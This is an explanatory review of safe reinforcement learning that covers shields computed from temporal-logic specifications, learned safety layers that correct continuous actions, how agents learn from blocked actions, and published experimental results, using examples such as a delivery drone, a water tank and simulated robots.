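# Shields and safety layers that block unsafe actions during reinforcement learning

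## Why block unsafe actions instead of punishing them, and what does the agent learn from a blocked action?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, called the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for picking an action in each state, and the agent tries to learn a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. In an MDP, the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

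*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer et al., 2025), a review of the field, uses a delivery drone as its example. The states are cells in a grid laid over the drone's surroundings, and the actions are north, east, south and west. Wind from the southwest makes the outcome uncertain. From one cell, flying north takes the drone to the next cell north with probability p, and with probability 1 − p the wind carries it into a building. The agent that controls the drone earns a reward for reaching the target and knows none of these probabilities at the start. It has to explore by trying actions whose consequences it does not yet know. Some of those actions crash the drone into the building, which is a violation, an event that the safety specification forbids.

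### Why a penalty comes too late

Subtracting points for every crash cannot keep learning safe, because the agent must crash before it receives the penalty. Q-learning, a typical algorithm, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run reward that follows from taking action a in state s. After each step, it moves that estimate a small way towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state and γ is a discount on later rewards. The penalty enters only through r, and only after a crash. One crash shifts the estimate by a fraction of the penalty, so the agent may need to crash several times before it learns to avoid the action.

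Suppose the wind pushes the drone into the building on one in twenty flights through a narrow gap. The chance that ten flights in a row go well is 0.95 to the tenth power, about 60%, and after those ten flights the gap looks like an excellent route. Even with perfect estimates, the agent may still prefer the gap. If the gap is worth 10 points when all goes well and a safe detour is worth 8, the gap has an expected value of 9.5 − 0.05C for a crash penalty C, so it remains the optimal route for any penalty below 30. A designer can raise C, but needs to know the crash probability to know how far. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) describes penalty methods as sensitive to the choice of weights.

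Experiments show both problems. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents without a shield were generally less safe despite a strong penalty, because frequent positive rewards outweighed the rarer bad outcomes. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent without a shield reached a reasonable reward on a course with lava but kept committing violations throughout training. In another task, where an adversary chased it, the agent never learned to evade.

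Penalties have the advantage of needing no model of the environment. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) see much potential for them where unsafe actions cause no major damage.

Könighofer and colleagues sort the field into three approaches: shaping the reward, adding a second cost function as a constraint, and blocking unsafe actions at runtime. The constrained approach maximises reward subject to a budget on expected total cost. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue that this budget still permits rare catastrophes on individual runs because it limits only the average cost. In their tests on a simulated car, a well-known constrained method had the most violations of the four methods compared on one task and the second most on the other.

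There are two main kinds of blocker. A shield lets only safe actions through, and is computed in advance from a temporal-logic specification and a model of the environment. A safety layer is added to the end of a policy and changes a continuous action, such as a motor force, to the nearest one that a learned model predicts will satisfy the constraints. Robotics researchers often call a blocker in a continuous system a "safety filter".

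### Before or after the choice

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, put the shield in one of two places. A pre-shield, which they call "preemptive", gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from at every step. If the policy is a set of probabilities, the unsafe actions get probability zero and the probabilities of the others are scaled up to sum to one. The learning algorithm must be able to accept such a list. Several common algorithms have a version that can, but a pre-shield can be hard to add to those that don't.

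A post-shield ("post-posed" in the 2017 paper) acts after the agent chooses an action. It passes safe actions on unchanged and replaces unsafe ones. The agent needs no information about the shield, so a post-shield also works on a policy that is already trained. A safety layer also acts after the agent chooses an action.

Replacing unsafe actions is convenient, but it distorts what the agent tries. Krasowski and colleagues point out that moving each unsafe action to the nearest safe one concentrates experience at the boundary of the safe set, while using a fixed emergency action makes the agent practise that action too often. Alshiekh and colleagues reduce the problem by letting the agent rank actions and having the shield execute the highest-ranked safe one.

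### Crediting a replaced action

When actions are discrete, a pre-shield ensures that the executed action is always the one the agent chose. A post-shield can replace the agent's choice, which leaves open what the agent should record. Suppose the drone is hovering beside a building and the agent chooses east, into the wall. The shield flies it south instead, and the agent loses one point for the step. The designer has to decide whether and how this should change the agent's estimate for "east".

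One option is to penalize the agent for the blocked action. If the shield blocks a move east, the agent records a reward of, say, −10 for east and learns that it was a bad move there, without crashing. This is partly a harmless version of the penalty method, but the agent is penalized only for actions it has actually proposed. Alshiekh and colleagues state that the final policy is not guaranteed to avoid unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

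Another option is to give the proposed action, east, the reward from the executed action, south. The agent then learns that choosing east beside the wall loses one point and leads safely south, which is true as long as the shield is there. An optimal policy can then include unsafe proposals, so again the shield has to stay. Some recent systems are designed to depend on the shield in this way. *FAITH* (2026) updates its policy using the proposed actions and the returns from the filtered run, with no safety term in the reward. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and deployment, and the policy learns to "cooperate with the filter" by avoiding needless overrides.

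The agent can also update only its estimate for south, the action that took place. Könighofer and colleagues recommend tying the reward to the shield's action in this way. The update is then correct, but the agent learns nothing about east, whose estimate stays at its initial value. If that value was zero and every alternative has so far lost points, the agent will keep proposing east. Krasowski and colleagues expect this option to suit off-policy methods, which can learn from actions that their current policy did not pick, better than on-policy methods.

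Evidence is divided on whether penalizing blocked actions helps the agent learn. Krasowski and colleagues found that a penalty for triggering the safety check improved training on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor. But in the larger of Alshiekh and colleagues' two grid worlds, only an agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty found the optimal path. A plausible reason is that a penalty drives the agent away from the edge of the safe set, which hurts when the best route runs along that edge. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) report an extreme case in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*. They trained simulated robots with a filter and a penalty, in groups of three among four obstacles, and at most 12.4% reached their goals. They attribute this to the penalty discouraging robots from coming near anything, which every route through a crowded crossing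 requires.

### Convergence under a fixed shield

Convergence guarantees still hold when a blocker replaces some of the agent's actions, provided that the replacement rule stays fixed. If the blocker executes φ(s, a) when the agent proposes a in state s, the agent reaches s′ with probability P(s′ | s, φ(s, a)) and receives reward r(s, φ(s, a)). Both depend only on the current state and the proposed action, so the blocker and the environment together form a new MDP. Any algorithm that converges on every ordinary MDP therefore converges on this one too.

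Alshiekh and colleagues attach two conditions to the convergence argument. If the shield picks among several safe replacements at random, the probabilities must not change over time. If the shield has a memory, for instance because a valve must stay open for three seconds once opened, the agent must observe the state of that memory, because otherwise the next state depends on something the agent can't see. The argument also fails if the shield changes during training. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding*, which recomputes the shield as the model improves, reward recovered over time as the policy adapted to each new shield. This result is encouraging but doesn't prove convergence. The argument also doesn't help an algorithm that has no convergence guarantee without a shield, as is common with neural networks.

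Oh and colleagues proved that a policy trained with a safety filter can perform as well as the best policy that never violates safety, if the filter intervenes only when an action would take the agent outside the largest set of states in which safety can be maintained. The theorem also requires a safe start, an unchanging environment and filter, and continued use of the filter after training. The filter must stay in use because flying at the wall and flying south have the same effect in the new MDP, so an optimal policy may choose either.

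### Faster or slower learning

Blocking often speeds up learning, mainly because episodes (single runs from start to finish) no longer end in early crashes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in a grid with obstacles, a random policy crashed after about 12 steps without a shield, but with one it lasted about 47 steps and reached the goal. Reaching the goal, even by luck, gives the agent a reward to learn from. In the paper's pursuit task, "Evade", the shield seldom restricted anything that mattered, and the gain was marginal.

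Other results fit this pattern. Alshiekh and colleagues saw faster learning in grid worlds, a driving task and a water-tank task, but no change in the video game *Seaquest*. Oh and colleagues found that a car learned substantially faster under one of their two filters when it had to circle at speed near a wall. The effect was smaller when the car only had to reach a goal, because the shortest path was often safe anyway.

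A shield can also slow learning. Könighofer and colleagues warn that visiting unsafe states may help an agent generalise, and that a restrictive shield may hinder thorough exploration. In their windy-city demonstration, the drone learned faster and earned more reward with shields that allowed a 3% or 5% risk over 20 steps than with no shield. A shield that allowed no risk forced the drone onto a long detour and lowered its final reward.

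### Taking the blocker away

Carr and colleagues tested whether agents come to depend on a shield, using six tasks in which the agent sees only part of the state. They trained with a shield for 1,000 episodes, then removed it either at once or by gradually lowering the probability of applying it to zero. The violation counts are averages over the six tasks. Each run lasted 5,000 episodes, with at most one violation per episode.

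| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

During the gradual removal of the shield, the agent experiences the consequences of its unsafe choices a few at a time, when it already has a good policy to fall back on. Penalties can then teach it with far fewer violations. The agent still committed 27 violations, so the method makes sense only where a few are tolerable.

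Later experiments show how much performance can drop when a filter is suddenly removed. Yang and colleagues trained a simulated robot to cross a field of obstacles with a filter based on a control barrier function, a measure of safety that the filter prevents from falling too fast. Over 1,000 random test courses, the robot succeeded 98.8% of the time with the filter and 38.7% without it. A robot trained without a filter succeeded 51.4% of the time, so filtered training produced a policy that did worse on its own than one from ordinary training. Adding a penalty for proposing unsafe actions during filtered training raised success without the filter to 92.7%. Training with the penalty but no filter gave 91.9%, so most of the improvement came from the penalty, and the filter mainly contributed safety during training. These figures are success rates, so they don't show how many safety violations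 occurred.

Gadipudi and colleagues counted collisions in 300 test episodes per method, with three robots and four obstacles. They trained robots behind a filter using soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that here learned from proposed actions rather than executed ones. Once the filter was removed, the robots collided in 98.3% of episodes. The researchers attribute this to "action aliasing", in which many proposed actions lead to the same executed action, so the algorithm overvalues the unsafe ones. Learning only from executed actions cut the collision rate to 8.0%. The remaining collisions occurred because a filter that prevents near-collisions also keeps them out of the training data. The researchers therefore generated artificial near-collision states, computed the filter's action in each, and trained the policy to imitate those actions. With this extra training, collisions fell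 to zero whether the algorithm learned from executed or proposed actions, which suggests that the missing data mattered more than which actions it learned from.

Across all training settings, the policies that relied on local sensing ran for 1,800 episodes without a filter and had no collisions. If the episodes are independent, the true collision rate could still be as high as about one in 600. With sixteen robots instead of three, the policies trained in the four-obstacle setting collided in 7% of episodes. The practical reason to remove the filter anyway is that, for twenty robots, the joint filter needs every robot's state and takes 16.9 milliseconds per step, a third of the time available. Each robot's own policy takes 0.6 milliseconds.

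## How does a shield computed from a temporal-logic specification prevent violations?

A shield prevents violations by allowing only actions that leave the agent a way to stay safe forever. An algorithm computes these actions in advance for every situation in a model of the environment. A car heading for a cliff must brake long before the edge, so checking only the next step would often be too late. The idea of a shield comes from hardware design. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) proposed attaching a small correcting circuit to designs too complex to verify, such as a traffic-light controller that must never give two crossing roads a green light at once.

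Alshiekh and colleagues adapted the idea to reinforcement learning and explain it with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, a closed valve lets in nothing, and between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The agent has to discover how the energy needed to keep the water warm depends on the water level, and learn when to open and close the valve to save energy. The shield enforces the rules while the agent learns.

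### Turning the rules into an automaton

The designer starts by writing the rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for statements about sequences of events. Besides the usual "and", "or" and "not", LTL has operators for time: G means "always", X "at the next step", F "eventually" and U "until". With one step per second, the tank's rules include:

- G(0 < level < 100)
- G((closed ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))

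The top formula requires the level to stay strictly between 0 and 100 litres at every step. The one below it requires that if the valve is closed now and open one second from now, it must still be open two and three seconds from now. A corresponding formula applies the same rule to closing the valve.

These are safety specifications, so any violation can be detected after finitely many steps. "The drone arrives within 30 minutes" is also a safety specification, because after 30 minutes it is clear whether the drone has met it. "The drone eventually arrives" is not, because a drone that hasn't arrived yet might still do so. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains that a shield can help with such goals only indirectly, for example by keeping the drone from draining its battery before it arrives.

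A standard algorithm translates any LTL safety specification into a safety automaton, a finite-state machine that reads what happened at each step, updates its state, and enters an error state when a violation occurs. The tank's automaton reads the valve setting and whether the level is below 1 litre, between 1 and 99, or above 99. It also tracks whether the valve has had its current setting for one second, two seconds, or three or more. The valve has two settings, so there are six combinations of setting and duration.

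### Describing what the environment can do

The safety automaton can detect an overflow but not predict one, so the designer also supplies an abstraction, which is a simplified finite model of the environment. The designer chooses a function that labels each state of the real MDP, for example with the water level. The abstraction is a second automaton that reads labels and actions, and it must accept every sequence that the real MDP can produce. It may also accept sequences that never actually happen, which makes the shield more cautious than necessary but never less safe.

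An abstraction can be much simpler than the environment. It contains no probabilities, and it can be finite even if the environment has infinitely many states. The tank's abstraction needs only the water level and the limits on flow. The level rises by 0 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open and falls by 0 to 1 litre per second when it is closed. The abstraction leaves out the heater because energy use doesn't affect safety.

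### Solving a game against the environment

Alshiekh and colleagues combine the two automata into a game between the agent and the environment. Each state of the game pairs a state of the safety automaton with a state of the abstraction. In every round, the environment picks the next observation, the agent picks an action, and both automata move. The agent wins if the safety automaton never reaches its error state. The environment may make any move that the abstraction permits, however unlikely. If it makes any other move, the agent wins, because the shield only has to work in environments that match the abstraction.

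The tank's game has 602 states, which is about what six valve situations and a hundred water levels would give. An algorithm then finds the winning region, the set of states from which the agent can stay safe whatever the environment does. It works backwards from the unsafe states, which it labels as losing. It then adds every state in which the environment has a move that leaves the agent with only losing options, and repeats this until there are no more to add. The remaining states form the winning region. The running time is proportional to the size of the game graph.

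In the case of overflow, counting in whole litres, the level can rise by 2 litres if the valve has to stay open for one more second, so every such state at 98 litres or more is losing. If the valve has to stay open for two more seconds, the level can go from 96 to 98 to 100, so states from 96 litres up are losing. Opening a closed valve commits the agent to keeping it open for three seconds. From 94 litres, the level could reach 96 with two seconds still to go, which is a losing state. From 93 litres, it can reach at most 93 + 3 × 2 = 99. The shield therefore blocks "open" above 93 litres. A closed valve at 94 litres is still in the winning region, because the agent can leave it closed.

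The lower limit follows in the same way. Once closed, the valve must stay closed for three seconds, during which the tank can lose 3 litres. The shield therefore blocks "close" below 4 litres, since a tank starting at 3 litres could run dry, while one starting at 4 would keep at least 1 litre. If the valve is already closed and the level falls to 1 litre, the shield opens it, because one more second could empty the tank. Opening at that level is safe because the inflow is at least 1 litre per second, enough to match the largest possible outflow. The valve then stays open until the level reaches 4 litres.

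Sometimes no winning region exists. In a 7-litre tank, opening the valve when the level is 1 litre could cause an overflow within three seconds, so the agent could never safely open it. But the tank runs dry if the valve never opens and overflows if it never closes, so no shield can enforce the rules for this tank.

Once the algorithm has found the winning region W, the shield can use it to identify safe actions. Let δ(g, l, a) be the state that the game reaches from state g when the observation is l and the agent takes action a. The safe actions in state g under observation l are those for which δ(g, l, a) lies in W. Pre-shields and post-shields both use this set.

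### Why the shield is correct and blocks no more than it must

Alshiekh and colleagues prove two properties. The first, correctness, means that the agent never violates the specification and always has at least one action available. The game starts in the winning region. From any state in that region, at least one action keeps the game in the region whatever the environment does, because the backward computation would otherwise have removed the state. The shield allows only such actions, so the game never leaves the winning region. The safety automaton can reach its error state only if the environment has already done something that the abstraction rules out. The proof does not depend on the learning algorithm, so the shield protects an untrained agent that acts at random as well as a trained one.

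The other property, minimal interference, means that the shield blocks an action only when it has to. The proof considers a hypothetical environment in which every move that the abstraction permits has a positive probability. If the agent opens the valve at 94 litres in this environment, there is some probability that three seconds of full inflow and no outflow follow, and the tank then overflows whatever the agent does next. Likewise, after any blocked action, the environment can force a violation in finitely many steps, and a finite sequence of permitted moves has a positive probability. This environment is consistent with the abstraction and the events so far, so it could be the real one, and any correct shield must block the action.

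The shield's interference is therefore minimal only relative to the abstraction. If the real tank's outflow never fell below half a litre per second, the level could rise by at most 4.5 litres in three seconds, and opening the valve at 95 litres would be safe. A shield built from the looser limits would still block it. The designer has to supply a more precise model for the shield to permit more actions.

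### The 2018 experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on five tasks. Computing the shield took 2 seconds or less on a desktop computer in the tasks for which they report the time.

| Task | Safety rules | Time to compute shield | Result with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 grid with bombs | No crashes; at most two steps in a row on a bomb | 2 s | No negative rewards; faster learning |
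| 15×9 grid with a moving opponent | No crashes into walls or the opponent | 0.6 s | No negative rewards; best path found in one setting |
| Simulated car | No crashes into walls | 2 s | No crashes; faster learning |
| *Seaquest* | Surface before oxygen runs out; do not surface early without a diver | Not given | No violations; reward unchanged |
| Water tank | Level and valve rules | Under 1 s | Best policy found sooner |

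Without a shield, the agents in both grid worlds collected negative rewards, and the car was still crashing at the end of the simulation. In the smaller grid, the shielded agent and an ordinary unshielded agent reached the maximum reward, but an unshielded agent with a large penalty for unsafe actions never did. In the water tank, all agents found an optimal policy, with or without a shield.

In the car example, the shield has to plan ahead because the car turns slowly. The car moves 3 pixels per step and can turn by at most 7.5 degrees, so a 90-degree turn takes 12 steps. If it is heading straight at a wall when it starts the turn, it gets about 23 pixels closer before the turn is complete. The shield receives a warning when a wall is less than 60 pixels away, which leaves enough room to turn.

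These results provide little evidence about how well shields work with an imperfect model. In the grid worlds, the shield had an exact model of the environment, so the proof guaranteed no violations. Apart from the effects on learning, the experiments mainly confirm that the shields were quick to compute. In *Seaquest*, the agent saw only the screen images, while the shield read the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of rescued divers directly from the simulator's internal state. A real submarine would have to measure these quantities with sensors that can fail. The paper also plots rewards without counting the violations of unshielded agents, so it is unclear how many violations the shields prevented.

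### A drone with a hostile neighbour

A demonstration in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* tracks violations. The agent flies a delivery drone through a grid of buildings that it shares with a second drone. In the shield's model, the second drone tries to collide with the agent's drone, so the guarantee against collisions holds however the second drone behaves, as long as it makes only the moves in the model.

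Averaged over five runs, the agent with a pre-shield had no violations and converged in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent needed. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and reached a similar reward, but only after colliding during training. The hard part of the task was avoiding the other drone, which the shield handled. A shield that plans for a hostile pilot can block moves that would be safe near an ordinary one, but this caution had little effect on the final reward here.

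### How far the computation scales

The main obstacle is the number of states, which multiplies with every new variable. If a second tank shared the first one's water supply, the game would grow from 602 states to about 360,000, and a third tank would bring it to more than 200 million. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the current limit as billions of states and says that real applications may need far more.

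Leaving out whatever is irrelevant to safety makes a shield much easier to compute. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) describes shields for the video game *Pac-Man*, in which the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. A full model has about 10^50 states because it must record which dots remain, but a model without the dots has only about 10^12. The researchers split these into many separate checks of roughly a million states each and looked only ten steps ahead. For the largest maze, with four ghosts, this took 269,426 checks and about five and a half hours on a single processor core.

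Several ghosts can slowly surround the player, and a shield that looks only ten steps ahead may not detect the trap until it is too late to escape. In a small maze with one ghost, the shield raised the share of training games won from 4% to 84%. In the largest maze, the agent won no games with or without the shield, although the shield improved its average score. These shields also limit the probability of a violation rather than ruling it out.

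Rules about motion enlarge the game in another way, because the shield has to remember earlier positions. Speed depends on the last two positions, acceleration on the last three, and so on. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, reduce the work by first solving the game for the speed limit alone and discarding every losing sequence of positions. They then add the limit on acceleration, followed by the limits on higher derivatives. On a grid of about 65,000 positions, with limits on speed and three further derivatives, this took 24 seconds on a laptop, while solving for all the limits at once exceeded the 60-second cutoff. With a faster vehicle and looser limits, the early rounds discarded nothing, and both methods ran out of time.

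Continuous quantities raise a different problem, because they have infinitely many values. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that divides the state space into rectangular cells and solves the game on the cells. An action is safe in a cell only if every cell it can lead to is safe. For the general systems that the tool accepts, no algorithm can always determine which cells an action can lead to, so the tool simulates the system from evenly spaced points in each cell. With four points per variable, each cell needs 16 starting points for two variables and 4,096 for six. The simulations can miss a rare outcome, in which case the shield may allow an unsafe action. The shield therefore has no absolute guarantee, and users have to test the finished shield statistically.

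Basic statements in ordinary LTL can also only be true or false, so designers must divide numerical quantities into ranges by hand. *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that lets designers write numerical conditions directly. For example, the rules might require an output above 9 in the step after any input below 10, and an output no larger than the input whenever the input is at least 10. If an input of 5 is followed by an input of 10, the only permitted integer output is 10, so the shield changes a proposed 11 to 10. The method replaces each numerical condition with a true-or-false variable, computes a shield for the simplified rules, and uses a solver to find a suitable number while the system runs. Finding the number took about 0.16 milliseconds per step on average, which is fast enough for many control systems.

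*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* introduces TempestPy, a Python library that computes the risk of every action before training begins. It then adds a pre-shield or post-shield to any environment that follows Gymnasium, a widely used programming interface for reinforcement learning. Users of the older Tempest tool had to write the code connecting the shield to the environment themselves. TempestPy can also compute guaranteed risk limits for games that combine chance with hostile opponents.

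The user still has to write a model of the environment and a function that matches each observation to a state in that model. MiniGridSafe, a companion library of grid worlds, generates the model automatically, but most other environments have no automatic translation into a model. TempestPy also stores every state individually, which restricts it to small state spaces. Its developers plan to add symbolic methods, which use formulas to represent large sets of states.

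## How does a learned safety layer correct an action, and how good is the evidence for it?

A safety layer learns from recorded data how a system responds to actions, so it does not need the hand-written model that a shield requires. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, designed it for physical systems such as data-centre cooling plants, whose operators often have logs of past measurements. Actions in these systems are continuous, so a designer cannot check them one by one. The safety requirement is a set of limits on safety signals, which are measured quantities such as temperature or the distance to an obstacle.

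### Predicting the next signal

The layer predicts the value of each safety signal one step ahead:

- next signal ≈ c(s) + g(s)·a

Here c(s) is the signal's current value in state s, and the action a is a list with one number per actuator. The list g(s) has the same length and gives the signal's sensitivity to each of those numbers. The dot product g(s)·a multiplies the matching entries and adds the results.

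A small neural network computes g(s) from the state, and ten hidden units were enough in the 2018 experiments. The training data are single steps, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. Training minimises the squared difference between the predicted and actual next signal. Because the model covers only single steps, the data can come from any mixture of human operators and control programs.

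The prediction can depend on the state in a complicated way, but in any given state it is linear in the action, so an exact formula gives the closest safe action. Dalal and colleagues also tried a network that took the state and the action together as input. It could correct actions, but each correction required a numerical search that was slow, sensitive to its settings and prone to stopping at a local optimum.

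### The correction formula

Let μ be the action that the policy proposes and C the limit on the signal. If c + g·μ is at most C, the layer leaves the action alone. Otherwise, it looks for the closest action whose predicted signal is exactly C. With two actuators, these actions form a straight line, and the shortest path to it from μ runs at a right angle, which is the direction of g. The corrected action a* is therefore μ − λg for some number λ. Substituting this into c + g·a = C and solving for λ gives:

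- λ = max(0, (g·μ + c − C) / (g·g))
- a* = μ − λg

Suppose the signal is at c = 0.8, the limit is C = 0.9, the sensitivities are g = (0.2, 0.1) and the policy proposes μ = (1, 1). The predicted signal is 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.1, which is above the limit. The formula gives λ = (0.3 + 0.8 − 0.9) / 0.05 = 4, so the corrected action is (1 − 0.8, 1 − 0.4) = (0.2, 0.6). Its predicted signal is 0.8 + 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.9, which is at the limit.

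A correction that stops exactly at the limit leaves no room for error. If the true sensitivities are (0.3, 0.1), the corrected action takes the signal to 0.8 + 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.92, which violates the limit. Designers therefore give the layer a stricter limit than the real one. With C = 0.88 in the formula, the corrected action is (0.12, 0.56), and the signal reaches only 0.892 despite the same error in g. The right margin depends on how wrong the model can be, which the method does not bound.

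### The 2018 experiments

Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks. In two, the agent sets the velocity of a ball that must follow a moving target without leaving an interval or a cube. In the other two, it fires the engines of a spaceship that must reach a target without touching the walls of a corridor or a diamond-shaped arena. They trained the agents with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an algorithm whose policy outputs continuous actions directly.

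The researchers compared the layer with plain DDPG and with reward shaping, which here meant a penalty for coming within a certain distance of the boundary. They tried six distances, from 0.08 to 0.23, in spaces about one unit wide, and trained each version with 10 random seeds. There were no violations with the layer in any task with any seed, while a significant share of episodes ended in a violation under plain DDPG and under reward shaping at every distance. The best distance varied between tasks with no clear pattern.

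The layer also improved learning, because episodes no longer ended early at the boundary. In the spaceship tasks, where only reaching the target earned a reward, DDPG learned a useful policy only with the layer. Reward shaping worsened the results in these tasks and led to highly negative returns.

Dalal and colleagues reported zero violations, but they counted violations only in evaluation episodes, one run after each training episode. The count excludes the training episodes, in which DDPG normally explores by adding random noise to its actions.

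For each task, the model trained on 1,000 episodes of random actions, which ended at a time limit or when the agent crossed a boundary. The totals also exclude violations in these episodes. Dalal and colleagues compare such a crossing to a cautious backup controller taking over a real plant, which would make it a costly interruption rather than an accident, but this comparison holds only where such a backup exists.

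The layer's limits were inside the true boundaries, by 0.1 for the ball and 0.05 for the spaceship. The zero violations therefore show that this margin was large enough to cover the model's errors, not that its predictions were exact.

When Dalal and colleagues collected training data by repeating a single random action throughout each episode, the model's predictions became more accurate, but the safety layer performed worse. The layer needs data that show the effects of many different actions, and a low prediction error doesn't guarantee that the data do. Logs from a carefully run cooling plant may contain little such variety, and the researchers left tests on that kind of data to future work.

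### Where the formula can fail

The formula assumes that at most one limit requires a correction at a time. With several signals, the layer computes λ for each and applies only the correction with the largest λ. Suppose a ball is in the corner of a square at (0.85, 0.85), and both coordinates have a limit of 0.9. If the proposed move is (0.1, 0.08), the values of λ are 0.05 and 0.03, so the layer shortens only the horizontal move and the ball ends up at (0.9, 0.93). If the real wall is at 1, the margin keeps the ball from hitting it, and the layer can correct the vertical position at the next step. This may be why corners caused no trouble in the experiments. A general solver for quadratic programs can handle several limits at once, but it takes more computation.

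Momentum is a more serious problem. When a = 0, the model predicts no change in the signal, but a spaceship drifting towards a wall with its engines off still gets closer. No choice of g can correct this. Even a perfect one-step prediction could come too late, because at a speed of 0.4 and a maximum deceleration of 1, the ship needs a distance of 0.08 to stop, which is more than the margin of 0.05. A shield would use its winning region to rule out such a speed in advance. Dalal and colleagues restrict their claim to systems where adjusting one or a few steps is enough to stay safe, given some slack in the limits.

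The formula also doesn't account for the limits of the actuators. Suppose the signal has reached 0.95, the layer's limit is 0.9, and the sensitivities are only (0.02, 0.01). For a proposed action of (1, 1), λ is 160 and the corrected action is (−2.2, −0.6). If the engines accept only values from −1 to 1, the ship cannot carry out this action. Its strongest possible response, (−1, −1), leaves the predicted signal at 0.92, which is still above the limit. No feasible action exists, but the formula still returns an answer. The proof behind the formula assumes that a feasible action exists.

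### Independent tests

Other researchers have confirmed that the layer reduces violations, but rarely to zero. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021), a review with its own experiments, added the layer to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm. PPO with the layer had fewer violations than plain PPO or PPO with a penalty near the limit, and it learned no slower than PPO with the penalty. The slack, which determines how early the layer reacts, needed careful tuning.

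The benchmark suite *safe-control-gym* (2021) compared PPO with a safety layer to controllers that start from an approximate physical model. After training, PPO with the layer satisfied the constraints about as well as those controllers, but the layer needed far more training data. When a simulated quadrotor had to follow a path that extended beyond its permitted area, PPO with the layer struggled to balance following the path against staying inside the area.

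*Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports the least favourable results. The experiments covered six tasks with five seeds each, using TD3, a refinement of DDPG. The table shows the percentage of steps with a violation.

| Task | Training, plain TD3 | Training, with layer | Test, plain TD3 | Test, with layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
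| Four-legged robot with a speed limit | 62.6 | 8.0 | 95.3 | 12.7 |
| Balancing a pole | 20.0 | 18.3 | 12.9 | 7.0 |
| Quadrotor on a circular path | 42.2 | 39.4 | 48.4 | 18.8 |
| Point robot among hazards | 12.8 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| Robot arm pushing a cube | 12.4 | 12.9 | 12.6 | 6.3 |
| Car in traffic | 6.2 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 2.6 |

Zhang and colleagues blame errors in the linear model and the fact that the layer predicts only one step ahead. Their set-up was also unfavourable to the layer, which Dalal and colleagues had designed for smooth physical quantities. The signal was 0 on safe steps and 1 on unsafe ones, so it did not rise gradually as the agent approached a limit.

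Zhang and colleagues' own method used the same signal and did much better. It estimates the long-run cost of an action and corrects the action in up to 20 small steps. It also penalizes the policy during training for proposing actions with a high estimated cost. On the four-legged robot, violations at test fell to 0.6% of steps, compared with 38.9% when the method used the correction without the training penalty. Correcting actions based on their long-run cost was therefore not enough on this task, and the policy also had to learn to propose actions that needed little correction.

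In *GUARD*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested the layer on a wider range of simulated robots. It worked well on a drone with four control forces and an arm with three joints. On the Ant, a four-legged robot with eight motors, it had much higher costs than a method that learns the cost without assuming linearity. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the Ant's strongly nonlinear motion. The layer failed to produce safe policies on most task types, although it did well when the robot had to defend an area against intruders. Because the layer needed data to learn from, the first third of each training run had no safety constraint, so these results do not measure safety from the first step.

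### Learning through the correction

The learning algorithm can treat the layer's correction as part of the environment, or it can treat it as part of the policy and differentiate through the formula. The second option should give the policy more direct information about how the layer changes its actions, but much of that information is lost. In the worked example, the layer changes (1, 1), (1.2, 1.1) and every proposal further out in the direction of g to (0.2, 0.6). A small change in that direction doesn't affect the executed action, so the gradient in that direction is zero and the policy gets no signal to move back towards the safe side. Gadipudi and colleagues observed this "action aliasing" in their robots.

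*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) proves that the best achievable performance is the same for both options. The individual updates are also identical for algorithms that sample actions from a learned distribution and estimate only the value of states. The options differ for algorithms with deterministic policies, such as TD3. Treating the correction as part of the environment moves the problem to the critic, the network that estimates the long-run reward of each action. A perfect critic would assign the same value to all proposals that lead to the same executed action, and so would also give the policy no gradient, but a real critic's errors can leave a usable one.

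The experiments with TD3 fit this explanation. Treating the correction as part of the environment clearly worked better than differentiating through it on a quadrotor, a navigation task and an energy management task, because several runs that differentiated through it failed to converge. On a simple pendulum, the two methods performed nearly equally.

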